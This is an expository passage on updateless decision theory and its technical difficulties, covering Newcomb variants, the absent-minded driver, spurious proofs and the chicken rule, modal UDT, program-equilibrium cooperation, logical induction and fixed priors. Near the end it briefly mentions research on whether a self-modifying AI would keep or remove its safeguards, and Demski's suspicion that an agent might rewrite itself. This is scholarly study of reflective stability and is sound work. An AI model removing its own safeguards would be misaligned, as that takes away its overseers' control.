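Both changes are necessary, as a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it forecasts that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the two policies are worth

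Take only the second box if it is full, otherwise take both: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

Always take both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

An agent that chooses a decision rule after conditioning on seeing a full box will still prefer a rule that takes both boxes, because the million is there in every case it considers. MacDermott and colleagues remark that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a rule instead of a decision matters if the agent still conditions on its observations.

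Their third test is a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code. Each agent does best if it defects while the other cooperates, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The result depends on what it means to intervene on a decision rule. On a physical reading, the intervention changes one agent and leaves its twin alone. On a logical reading, it changes the result of the shared code wherever that code runs. Functional decision theory (FDT) uses the logical reading and is updateless, and MacDermott and colleagues add an updateful version to complete the set:

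| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The row for updateless CDT shows that choosing a policy is not enough to coordinate with a twin. The agent must also assume that the policy governs the twin's behaviour. UDT1.1 makes the same assumption in Dai's problem of the two copies, where it takes each row of the table to describe what both copies do.

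The framework does not separate UDT1 from UDT1.1, because its updateless theories all select a complete decision rule. MacDermott and colleagues note in a footnote that FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, selects only the output for the current observation, as UDT1 does. For simplicity, MacDermott and colleagues treat it as selecting the whole rule. They are also unsure how to classify Dai's theory. He intended it to be evidential, but it seems to disagree with updateless EDT on cases like the chewing-gum problem, so they prefer to class it with the logical reading of causality. They say the comparison is hard because neither UDT nor FDT has a formal definition. McAllister's formulas formally define the rule of choice, but not M, which contains the disputed notion of dependence.

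### The absent-minded driver

Economists had already described a problem, with no predictor, in which an agent does worse by choosing afresh at the moment of action. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his midnight drive home. The second exit from the highway takes him home and is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The intersections look the same to him, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

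If the driver must decide in advance either to exit or to continue at every intersection, continuing is better because it is worth 1 and exiting is worth 0. When he reaches an intersection under this plan, he can reason that he is equally likely to be at either one. Exiting now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so he wants to abandon the plan. But if he would exit at any intersection, he can't have passed one already. He must therefore be at the first one, where he should continue, and this returns him to his original plan and the same reasoning for abandoning it.

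Allowing him to choose at random improves the plan. Let p be the probability that he continues at each intersection. He reaches the second exit and takes it with probability p(1 − p), and he reaches the motel with probability p². The value of the plan is therefore

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p = 2/3, and the plan is then worth 4/3.

Now suppose that he reaches an intersection and reconsiders. Let α be the probability that it is the first one. Out of every 300 trips under his plan, he reaches the first intersection 300 times and the second 200 times, so α = 300/500 = 0.6. If he evaluates a new value of p to use from here on, he gets

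α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(p + 4(1 − p))

The first term covers the case where both intersections lie ahead, and the second covers the case where only one does. Piccione and Rubinstein show that the best p is now (7α − 3)/(6α), or zero if that is negative. With α = 0.6, it is 1/3. By the driver's new calculation, changing p from 2/3 to 1/3 raises the expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But a plan of continuing with probability 1/3 at every intersection has an expected payoff of 4/3 − 3/9 = 1, which is less than the 4/3 from his original plan.

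Repeating the calculation doesn't bring him back to the original plan either. A lower p makes it more likely that he is at the first intersection, which changes α and therefore the best p. The two values are consistent with each other only when p = 4/9, and that plan is worth 32/27, or about 1.19.

Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox because none of the usual reasons for changing a plan applies. The driver's preferences are constant, and he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection. They see a conflict between two principles. One permits an agent to carry out an optimal plan without rechecking it unless its information or preferences have changed. The other requires the agent to always maximise expected payoff given its current beliefs.

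Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the two stages do differ but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. Their driver controls only the choice he is making now, and treats his choice at the other intersection as fixed. Suppose that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, so that α is again 0.6. The values of his two options are

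Exit now: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

Continue now: 0.6 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. The earlier calculation gave 1/3 because it varied what he does at both intersections but kept the value of α from the old plan.

The reply shows that the best plan passes this test, but the test cannot replace planning, because in problems of this kind other choices can pass it too, including some that are worse as plans. If the driver may not randomise, no plan passes. A driver who always continues would gain by exiting now, and one who always exits would gain by continuing now, even though always continuing is the better plan. The reply also depends on how the problem represents the driver's knowledge. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* drops the assumption that the decision points divide into separate groups whose members the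 driver cannot tell apart, and constructs a case in which the best plan is not optimal at the moment of action.

UDT goes back to evaluating the plan. It needs no value for α because the calculation doesn't use the driver's location. S receives the same input at both intersections, so if it doesn't randomise, it returns the same output at both. It therefore compares 0 for exiting with 1 for continuing, and continues. UDT1 is sufficient for this version. Philosophers call keeping to a plan in this way resolute choice.

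The fault Dai later found in UDT1 also appears when the agent randomises. In September 2009 he wrote the driver's trip as a world program that passes S a random string at each intersection, and said that S would return "exit" on a third of the possible strings. Suppose the string is 1, 2 or 3. Of the eight possible policies, the three that exit on exactly one number have the highest expected value, 4/3, and UDT1.1 picks one of them. A UDT1 agent chooses its response to each number separately. If it assumes that it will respond the same way to all three, it always continues and gets 1. If it assumes that it will continue on the other two, exiting on the current number looks best. The same reasoning applies to each number, so it always exits and gets 0. Dai's 2009 solution therefore relied on a search over whole policies that his stated rule did not include.

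### The size of the search

UDT1.1 needs a much longer search than UDT1 to achieve coordination. The number of policies is the number of outputs raised to the power of the number of inputs. With two outputs and three inputs, UDT1 compares two options when an input arrives, while UDT1.1 compares 2³ = 8. With two outputs and 100 inputs, UDT1 still compares two, and UDT1.1 compares about 10³⁰.

The number grows faster still for an agent that acts repeatedly, because every possible history of observations counts as a separate input. The first post of *UDT1.01* considers an agent that acts after every history of fewer than n observations, starting with the empty history. If there are two possible observations and two possible actions at each step, the totals are

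| Length n | Histories after which the agent acts | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 |
| 10 | 1,023 | About 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |

In general, an agent with |A| possible actions and |O| possible observations at each of n steps has roughly |A| to the power of |O|ⁿ policies, and it must spend time evaluating each one. The number of policies grows double-exponentially with n, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

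In general, even a clever search cannot rule out a policy without considering it if the agent might be in any environment, because for every policy some environment rewards following it exactly and punishes every departure. Writing down an arbitrary environment takes a double-exponential quantity of numbers, because the chance of the next observation may depend on what the agent would do after every history. *UDT1.01* attributes the slow progress on UDT to allowing such general environments. The theory appears to need no learning from observations only because the description of the problem already contains an enormous amount of information about the environment.

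### Going back to local choices

Diffractor therefore restricts the environments and returns to something closer to UDT1. The aim is an agent that improves its policy one situation at a time and reaches a good policy, though not necessarily the best one.

The main restriction is that the probability of each observation must be an affine function of the agent's probabilities of acting. If the agent becomes slightly more likely to perform an action in one situation, the effect on a later observation is then the same whatever it does elsewhere. This makes it possible to describe the environment by listing how much the action in each situation influences the observation in every other situation. According to Diffractor's *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)*, the list needs about |A| · |O|²ⁿ numbers, or about two million for n = 10 with two actions and two observations.

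If an environment does not satisfy the condition, the agent can approximate it with one that does. The agent starts from an estimate of its present policy and works out how expected utility would change if it performed an action slightly more often, just as a straight line approximates a curve near a point.

The series illustrates this with a game in which the agent may take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It wins 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 otherwise, and the monster is prepared with the same probability, p, that the agent fights. The expected utility is

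0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

This is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16. The agent fights if it believes that it fights less than a quarter of the time, because fighting slightly more often would then help, and takes the safe reward if it believes that it fights more often than that. As long as its beliefs about itself are accurate, its behaviour should settle near one fight in four without the agent solving for that value.

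The same method does not repair the coin example. If an agent thinks it would probably choose $10 on the other side, a slight shift towards $20 lowers its expected payment whenever r exceeds 2/3, so it stays with $10. Diffractor accepts this kind of failure in the hope that an agent with very many situations to adjust will seldom get stuck at a bad policy, just as neural networks trained by small steps often avoid getting stuck in practice. This is a conjecture about typical environments, and small, tightly coupled problems like the coin example may not be typical.

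An agent that chooses locally still has to decide whose beliefs to use, since its earlier and later selves may disagree about the effects of an action. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* separates the effects into groups:

- For effects on the future, the agent uses its present beliefs.
- For effects on its own past, which arise when something predicted the action, it uses the beliefs of the past self that the prediction affected.
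- For effects on branches that did not happen, it uses the beliefs of the latest self that did not yet know which branch it was in.

Under the last rule, an agent in counterfactual mugging goes back to the beliefs it held just before it learned how the coin fell, when paying was worth $4,950. A further term corrects for mistakes that the earlier self expected the later self to make. None of these rules is absolute. If the agent faces consequences far more important than its earlier self expected, they can outweigh the reasons for keeping to the earlier plan.

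The fourth post also notes that an earlier self doesn't need to know exactly how an action in one situation would influence every other situation. It only needs an estimate of how much the action adds to expected utility overall, such as a general belief that refusing to reveal secrets tends to increase it. The earlier self then has even fewer numbers to track, about |A| · |O|ⁿ, or 2,048 in the example with n = 10.

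This total still grows exponentially with n. Grouping similar situations could reduce it further, but Diffractor knows of no principled way to form the groups. By December 2025, five of the ten planned posts in the series had appeared, and the algorithm was due in the eighth.

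## How a program reasons about its own output

Both versions of Dai's theory compare options by supposing, for each one, that the agent's algorithm returns it. But the algorithm is a deterministic program that can return only one output for a given input, so supposing that it returns any other output means supposing something mathematically false. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible, and when it concerns a program's output it is also called a logical counterfactual. Ordinary logic doesn't help evaluate one, because everything follows from a contradiction. If a program in fact returns "two boxes", one can validly conclude that returning "one box" would have earned a billion dollars, and also that it would have earned nothing.

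People reason about impossible suppositions, and some of their conclusions seem better than others. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, the unproven and widely doubted claim that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If the claim were true, the encryption that protects the internet would fail. That conclusion would still seem right if someone proved the claim false, even though in pure logic the opposite conclusion would then be equally valid.

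Conditional probability does not avoid the difficulty. An agent that understands its own code well enough assigns probability zero to every output it will not return, and conditioning on such an output means dividing by zero. If the agent is somewhat uncertain about itself, the division is possible, but the result can mislead. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an agent that will almost certainly take a bad action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent has been damaged and should pay to be reset, so the best action looks worse than it is.

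Another approach is to extend the diagrams of causal decision theory with a node for the output of the agent's algorithm. In a prisoner's dilemma between twins, arrows run from this node to both players' actions, so changing it changes both. But to draw the diagram from a detailed model of the world, which consists of molecules or transistors, the agent would have to recognise its own algorithm among them. Finding exact copies would not be enough, since an opponent might do what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Drawing the diagram therefore requires a rule for how a change in one mathematical fact affects the others, and no satisfactory rule existed when Soares and Fallenstein wrote.

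### Searching for proofs

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev, working from an idea he shared with Nesov, replaced the search for a diagram with a search for proofs. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) uses a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about what programs do. A formal system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. The agent also has a halting oracle, which correctly answers whether any given program will eventually stop. A program that searches through all possible proofs for a proof of a particular statement stops only if such a proof exists, so the agent can use the oracle to find out whether PA proves the statement.

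A now stands for the agent's program and U for the world program, which returns a utility directly. The agent has the source code of both. In outline, Newcomb's problem becomes

```
U():
    small box = 1000
    large box = 1000000 if A() is 1, otherwise 0
    if A() is 1, return large box
    otherwise, return small box + large box
```

Here 1 means taking the large box alone and 2 means taking both. The first call to A is the forecast and the second is the choice.

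A simple agent might work as follows. For each action a, it looks for a number u such that PA proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". It then takes the action with the highest u. In Newcomb's problem, PA can prove two such statements from the code of U alone:

- if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000;
- if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000.

If these are the first proofs it finds, the agent takes one box.

Nobody has to tell this agent where the predictions of itself are. If the world program contained a disguised version of A, the agent could still get the same answer, as long as PA could prove that the disguised version always returns what A returns. This partly answers Dai's objection to world programs in which a programmer has marked the predictions in advance.

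The method also handles a problem that defeats an updateless version of CDT. A researcher who has obtained an agent's original code can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. A causal theorist treats his forecast as fixed because he already has the code, so even a CDT agent that chooses whole policies pays. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives the proof-searching agent three possible outcomes, in millions of dollars: 0, −100 and −150. There is a proof that refusing leads to 0, because the program in the researcher's forecast would refuse too. There is no such proof for paying, so the agent refuses.

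### Taking $5 instead of $10

The word "if" in these statements has a weaker meaning than it does in English. In PA, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, and the first statement it proves about taking $10 is "if the agent takes $10, then its utility is 0." The agent takes $5. Since it does not take $10, the statement is true, and the proof may be valid. Researchers call this a spurious proof.

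Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, first pointed out the danger. Slepnev, writing under his forum name cousin_it (2012), then constructed an example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. It relies on Löb's theorem, which says that for any statement X, if PA proves "if X is provable, then X is true", then PA proves X itself. PA therefore proves "if X is provable, then X is true" only for statements it can prove anyway, which is surprising because one might expect it to do so for every X.

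In Slepnev's example, a separate program called Q supplies the agent with a proof. The agent checks it, and if it is a valid proof that some action is best, takes that action. Q looks only for a proof of the following statement, X:

*If A takes $5, then U returns 5. If A does not take $5, then U returns at most 5.*

The second sentence looks false, since the agent would get $10 if it did not take the $5. But PA proves X:

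1. Suppose that X has a proof. Q will find it, and A will check it and take $5.
2. U then returns 5, which makes the first sentence true. The second sentence is also true, because A has taken $5.
3. PA can reproduce steps 1 and 2 from the source code, so it proves "if X is provable, then X is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

Q therefore finds a proof of X, and the agent takes $5. Every step of the proof is valid, and X is true. So requiring Dai's mathematical intuition module to produce only valid arguments is not enough, since a valid argument can lead the agent to the worse choice.

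Nesov compared Q's behaviour to "motivated skepticism", because Q ignores the natural proof that $10 is better and accepts only the spurious one. Q is an unusual program, but cousin_it describes how a designer might create a similar fault by accident. If U has to run a long calculation before it returns 10, the natural proof that $10 is better becomes longer, whereas the spurious proof doesn't need to cover that part of the program. A module that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs might then find the spurious proof first. If U returned 0 instead of 10 after the long calculation, the same module might take $5 because of a spurious proof and happen to be right.

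### The chicken rule

Slepnev's 2011 post already contained a safeguard, which Nesov had worked out that spring. It adds a step at the beginning of the agent's program:

1. If PA proves that A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a u such that PA proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If there is no such u for some action, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest u.

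Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe", and others call it the chicken rule. If the agent finds a proof that it will not take an action, it takes that action. The agent never finds such a proof in a sound formal system. If PA proved A() ≠ a for any action a, the agent would return an action that PA had proved it would not return, so PA would have proved something false.

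PA therefore cannot prove two different utilities for the same action. Suppose it proved both "if A() = a, then U() = u" and "if A() = a, then U() = v", with u ≠ v. Since U returns only one number, PA could then prove A() ≠ a. But a sound system never proves this about an agent that follows the chicken rule.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can therefore find only the values 1,000,000 and 1,000, and it takes one box. In the choice between $5 and $10, the code of U assigns 5 to taking $5 and 10 to taking $10, so the agent takes $10. Slepnev's spurious statement X is no longer provable, because X and the code of U together would imply that A does not take $10, and the chicken rule would then apply. The argument from Löb's theorem fails at its first step, because a proof of X would no longer lead the agent to take $5.

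A reader can work out what the agent will do, even though PA cannot prove it, because the reader assumes that PA is sound, which PA cannot prove about itself. The agent is still deterministic, but proving that it takes one box requires a formal system slightly stronger than PA.

The safeguard needs the oracle because step 1 requires the agent to establish that no proof of any length exists, and an ordinary program has to stop searching at some point. One of Slepnev's earlier versions searched for proofs up to a fixed length, but nothing in the world program determined what that length should be. With the oracle, the agent always returns the action that PA proves to be best, provided that PA proves a utility for every action. Otherwise, the rule gives no recommendation. Slepnev thought that he and Nesov had a good account of problems in which such proofs are easy to find, but not of a prisoner's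 dilemma between players with different payoffs.

Because PA never rules out any action, one can add "A() = a" to its axioms for each action in turn without creating a contradiction. A comment beneath the post welcomed this as a way to construct counterfactual worlds. A less enthusiastic reply argued that one could get much the same result by replacing the agent wherever it appears with an equivalent program that PA cannot analyse, but that anyone able to find all those places would already have solved the problem.

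### Searching from the best outcome down

A later version does without the chicken rule by changing the order of the search. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, tries the actions in a fixed order. It returns the first action for which it finds a proof that the action leads to that outcome. If it never finds one, it returns a default action.

In the choice between $5 and $10, this agent begins with the outcome 10. A spurious proof could mislead it only by showing that taking $5 leads to 10. The agent would then take $5 and U would return 5, so PA would have proved something false. A spurious proof that taking $10 leads to 0 would do no harm, because the agent considers 10 first and stops when it finds the natural proof that taking $10 leads to 10.

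This protection works only when the algorithm evaluates its own choices. Soares and Fallenstein apply the algorithm to a different program, one that always returns Low, and ask which action would be best for that program. The actions High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. PA easily proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3". If the search considers Med before High, it selects Med as the best action, even though High is better. The search cannot distinguish spurious conditionals from genuine ones when the program it is evaluating will never take the actions they describe.

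One objection is that a program with a fixed answer has no choices to evaluate. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* asks how complex a program must be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would qualify. But human advisers routinely say what someone else should have done, even when they know why that person acted differently. A complete theory of logical counterfactuals would presumably make sense of such advice, but the proof-based version does not.

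### Provability logic

Proofs about programs that refer to each other are untidy, because the details of the code get in the way. Slepnev and Fallenstein therefore moved the theory into provability logic, which keeps only the pattern of what is provable. The new version is known as modal UDT. In this logic, □p means that PA proves p. Löb's theorem becomes an axiom:

□(□p → p) → □p

Here the arrow means "if …, then …".

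The choice between $5 and $10 now takes two lines. Let a stand for "A takes $10" and u for "U returns 10", and let ↔ mean "if and only if". The world program returns 10 exactly when the agent takes $10, and the agent takes $10 exactly when PA proves that doing so leads to 10:

u ↔ a

a ↔ □(a → u)

Replacing u with a in the second line gives

a ↔ □(a → a)

PA certainly proves a → a, so the right-hand side is true and the agent takes $10.

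Provability logic provides a general method for solving such equations. Its fixed-point theorem states that if a sentence's definition refers to the sentence itself only inside boxes, the definition has a solution, and all its solutions are provably equivalent. Modal UDT satisfies this condition because the agent refers to the world only through what is provable. The world program may run the agent, so the agent can't run the world program without starting an endless loop. A computer can also decide whether a solution without variables is true, so it can calculate what the agent does in a given problem, even though the agent itself relies on an oracle.

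Fallenstein and Soares wrote a Haskell program to do this calculation. They tried a version of Newcomb's problem in which Omega fills the box only if PA proves that the agent will take one box. The program's output was that modal UDT takes its default action, whatever that is. This contradicted a result they thought they had proved on a whiteboard. They rechecked their proof, found a mistake, and arrived at the program's answer by hand.

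The forum thread *algorithmic formalization of fdt* began with a complaint that people disagree about what functional decision theory recommends, although nobody has to ask a human what a chess program would do. One answer pointed to the Haskell program and described functional decision theory as a family of theories and modal UDT as a specific algorithm, which as stated needs a hypercomputer, a machine more powerful than any ordinary computer. The Haskell program doesn't need one, but it can only analyse problems already written in provability logic.

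### The optimality theorem and its limits

In early 2015, Fallenstein proved that modal UDT can get the best possible result in problems that are provably extensional, or informally "fair". In these problems, the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes, not on how it reached its decision, and provability logic can prove this.

The theorem states that for every provably extensional problem, one can add a true axiom to PA so that modal UDT, searching for proofs in the stronger system, gets the best outcome that any agent could get. Since the outcome depends only on the action, a table can list the true outcome of each action. With this table as the new axiom, the agent can prove that the best action leads to the best outcome. It could go wrong only by first finding a proof that some action leads to an even better outcome. It would then take that action, and because the stronger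 system is sound, the better outcome would happen, which contradicts the table.

Adding the table as an axiom seems to give the agent the answer. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff later improved on this by replacing the table with a general axiom. The first axiom of this kind states that PA is consistent, the next that PA remains consistent with the first axiom added, and so on. For each problem in the class, an axiom far enough along this sequence is sufficient. The agent therefore needs stronger axioms for harder problems, but no special information about any of them.

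A related result is that modal UDT does at least as well as a rival theory on any provably extensional problem where modal UDT's formal system can prove which action the rival takes and what outcome the rival gets.

Despite these theorems, no single agent in this framework is best in every fair problem. The LessWrong user drnickbone had given the reason in words, and Fallenstein turned it into a proof. For any decision theory T that provability logic can express, one can construct a problem that gives the second-best outcome to every agent that takes the same action as T takes in that problem, and the best outcome to every agent that takes a different one. The problem is extensional, because all agents that take the same action get the same outcome. T gets the second-best outcome, and some other theory gets the best. A version of modal UDT with a stronger axiom can succeed in a problem designed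 to defeat a weaker version, but another problem will defeat the stronger one.

The class of fair problems also excludes those in which the predictor looks for a proof about the agent, since a true fact about what the agent does may have no proof in PA. The class does include Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, because the world program makes its forecast by running the agent. Herreshoff and a colleague found two proof-based problems that no theory of this kind can solve together. In both, the agent chooses between two actions, a and b. The outcome is good in the first problem if PA proves that the agent takes a, and in the second if PA proves that it takes b. Each problem can be solved separately, the first by an agent that always takes a and the second by one that always takes b.

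Suppose a theory T succeeds in both problems. PA then proves that T takes a in the first and b in the second, and therefore that T acts differently in the two. But if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every box in T's definition would be true and T would take the same action in both. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can do that only if it is inconsistent. So no T succeeds in both.

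The optimality theorem covers a predictor that runs the agent's code, but not one that reasons about the code from outside, as a human expert or a rival AI system might. This is a serious restriction because predictors are the main reason for having an updateless theory.

### Cooperation between programs

Löb's theorem, which leads an agent to take $5 in Slepnev's example, can also lead two agents to cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. Earlier researchers had described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It cannot be exploited, but two such programs defect against each other if their code differs in any detail.

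Barasz and colleagues examine a program they call FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also seems possible, since each copy's move depends on a proof about the other's. Let C be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If C is provable, each copy finds the proof and cooperates, so C is true. PA can prove this implication from the code, so by Löb's theorem it proves C. Slepnev had found this proof earlier, in an unpublished draft.

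The argument also works when the two programs are written in different languages, and even when they use different formal systems, if the systems have enough in common. As long as PA is sound, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates. A version of FairBot without an oracle, which searches proofs up to a fixed length, will also cooperate with itself if the limit is high enough.

FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues correct this with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It uses a slightly stronger system than PA for this second proof, because otherwise it could not cooperate with itself. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against programs that always cooperate.

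Neither program is the best possible, since for any program someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with everyone else. Barasz and colleagues also caution that perfectly reliable exchange of source code is an artificial assumption, and that their theorems show this kind of cooperation is possible but not practical. Still, the result partly answers Dai's doubt that logical correlation could coordinate agents with different code, because in this one game it can, without the agents first merging their preferences.

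Updateless decision theory (UDT) does not settle how agents should divide a gain. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* reports a game of Slepnev's in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human knows that the agent can predict people perfectly, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. The human gets more than the agent, even though the agent is the better predictor, because it treats her number as fixed and she counted on that.

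### Probabilities for mathematical statements

All these agents need a proof of exactly what each action leads to, whereas Dai's formula uses the probability of each combination of histories. If the world involves chance or is too complicated to analyse completely, an agent needs to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has neither proved nor disproved.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It works like a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and each day the algorithm sets a price between $0 and $1 for each share. That price serves as the statement's probability. A separate process slowly proves theorems, which settle some of the bets. The algorithm must set its prices so that no trader that runs efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only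 a limited loss. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can do this.

Many useful properties follow from this condition. The price of every provable statement approaches $1, and in the limit the prices obey the laws of probability. The algorithm can also recognise a pattern long before it has proofs of the individual cases. If no efficient trader can predict the remote digits of pi, the algorithm tends to price each of the ten possible values near 10 cents for a digit it has not had time to calculate. Logical induction therefore shows that an actual program can provably do part of what Dai assumed his mathematical intuition module could do.

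However, these guarantees apply only in the long run. They set no useful limit on how wrong the algorithm's current probability for a particular statement may be, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Because it keeps learning new mathematics, it is also an open question whether an updateless agent should use the algorithm's latest probabilities or earlier ones.

Logical induction does not solve the problem of logical counterfactuals either, because the spurious proof problem recurs with a conditional probability in place of an "if" statement. Consider an agent that chooses between $5 and $10 every day and uses the market's prices to estimate what each action would earn. If it wrongly believes that taking $10 would earn nothing, it takes $5. A trader who knows better can bet that taking $10 would earn $10, but the bet is called off each day that the agent takes $5. The market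 therefore loses almost no money on the wrong price, and nothing forces the price to change.

Making the agent occasionally act at random would give it evidence about every option, but this remedy fails when there are predictors, as Slepnev had already explained in discussions of his proof-based agents. Suppose that an agent in Newcomb's problem nearly always takes one box, and that the predictor runs a copy whose random actions are independent. When the agent takes both boxes at random, the copy has almost certainly taken one, so the large box is full and the agent gets $1,001,000. It concludes that taking both boxes is better by $1,000, as a CDT agent would. If the agent and its copy shared a single source of randomness, the copy would take both boxes whenever the agent did, and the agent would learn that this yields only $1,000. But somebody would have to identify every copy of the agent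 beforehand, which is the difficulty that the search for proofs was meant to avoid.

*Understanding Trust* (2025) deals with agents that can alter themselves. It sketches basic results on "tiling", the persistence of an agent's properties over time, for several versions of UDT that maximise expected utility. The motivation is safety, since an AI system that starts out with safeguards should not acquire a reason to remove them. The results are relevant to reflective consistency, which Dai said his proposal had not yet achieved. Reflective consistency is a different problem from evaluating an output that the agent will never return.

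## The prior that is never revised

Even with a complete theory of logical counterfactuals, UDT would need a prior, and a different prior can reverse its recommendation. A UDT agent always ranks policies by its original prior, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent gradually replaces its starting beliefs as evidence comes in.

In *SUDT*, a toy version of the theory, the probabilities belong to the possible worlds, and the agent uses an observation only to select which entry of its policy to follow. The agent can still respond to evidence, because the best policy may make the action depend on the observation, as the predictions did in Dai's urn example. In a comment on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Yudkowsky describes learning, from the updateless standpoint, as reacting to new information the way one's past self would have wanted.

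### How low the prior can go

In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, Omega pays $10,000 on heads and asks for $100 on tails. Let h be the prior probability of heads, and suppose that Omega's forecasts are always right. The policy of paying is worth

10,000h − 100(1 − h) = 10,100h − 100

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. The agent therefore pays if h exceeds 1/101, or about 1%.

| Prior probability of heads | Value of paying |
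|---|---|
| 50% | $4,950 |
| 10% | $910 |
| 2% | $102 |
| 1% | $1 |
| 0.5% | −$49.50 |

This calculation doesn't use the agent's posterior. Even if Omega shows the agent the coin and the agent is certain that it landed tails, the agent still pays if h was above 1/101. If Omega's forecasts are right with probability q, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + 100(2q − 1)), which is still about 1% when q is 0.99 but rises to 4.8% when q is 0.6.

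So a great deal depends on where h comes from. Abram Demski, in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), notes that people usually start the story when Omega announces tails, then have to construct an earlier state of belief in which both results were possible in order to apply UDT. A real agent started with some general prior long before the toss, rather than coming into existence just before it with exactly the right probabilities, and had to learn that Omega existed.

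### Lizards and weekly muggings

Demski imagines a prior that gives a 50% chance to Earth and a 50% chance to Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for having updateful policies. Paying Omega on Earth is worth $4,950 on average. If the lizards offer more than that for a policy of refusing to pay, the UDT agent refuses. Even if the prior probability of Lizard World is one in a million, a reward of about $5 billion is enough, and no amount of experience on Earth will make the agent disregard the lizards.

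An agent that has to learn what kind of world it is in can't easily leave such worlds out of its prior. It needs a broad prior, such as Solomonoff's, which gives some weight to every world that a program could generate, including many of this kind.

In Demski's other example, Omega returns every week and asks for another $100, always on the basis of the original coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Judged by the prior, each payment is as good a bet as the first, so a UDT agent pays forever. After a hundred weeks it has spent $10,000 on a possibility that it has known all along to be false. In *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (LessWrong, 2026), Demski writes that UDT "in some senses, does not learn".

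Demski suggests a condition called Eventual Learning. Let P₀ be the original prior, and let Pₙ be the beliefs that a Bayesian would hold after n weeks of observations. In week t, the agent follows the policy that is best according to P_f(t), where f(t) may lag far behind t but must grow without limit. Suppose f(t) is t/10, rounded down, and the agent learns in week 1 that the coin landed tails. It uses P₀ for nine weeks and pays $900. From week 10 its working beliefs include the result, and it stops paying. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the same agent would keep paying, because its working beliefs would never include the latest toss. Demski wants both results, though he does not claim that Eventual Learning is a requirement of rationality.

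An imagined critic in his essay defends the fixed prior. An agent that updates at all is dynamically inconsistent, the critic argues, and so has an incentive to turn itself into an agent that doesn't. Besides, UDT departs from the best play in the actual branch only when its prior contains a good reason to. Demski answers that a reason found in the prior is a good reason only if the prior describes reality well, which the standard puzzles simply assume. As for self-modification, he knew of no proof that a UDT agent would leave itself alone, and he suspected that one with a broad prior would rewrite itself out of ignorance. (*Understanding Trust*, of which he is a co-author, sketched some results of the missing kind the following year.)

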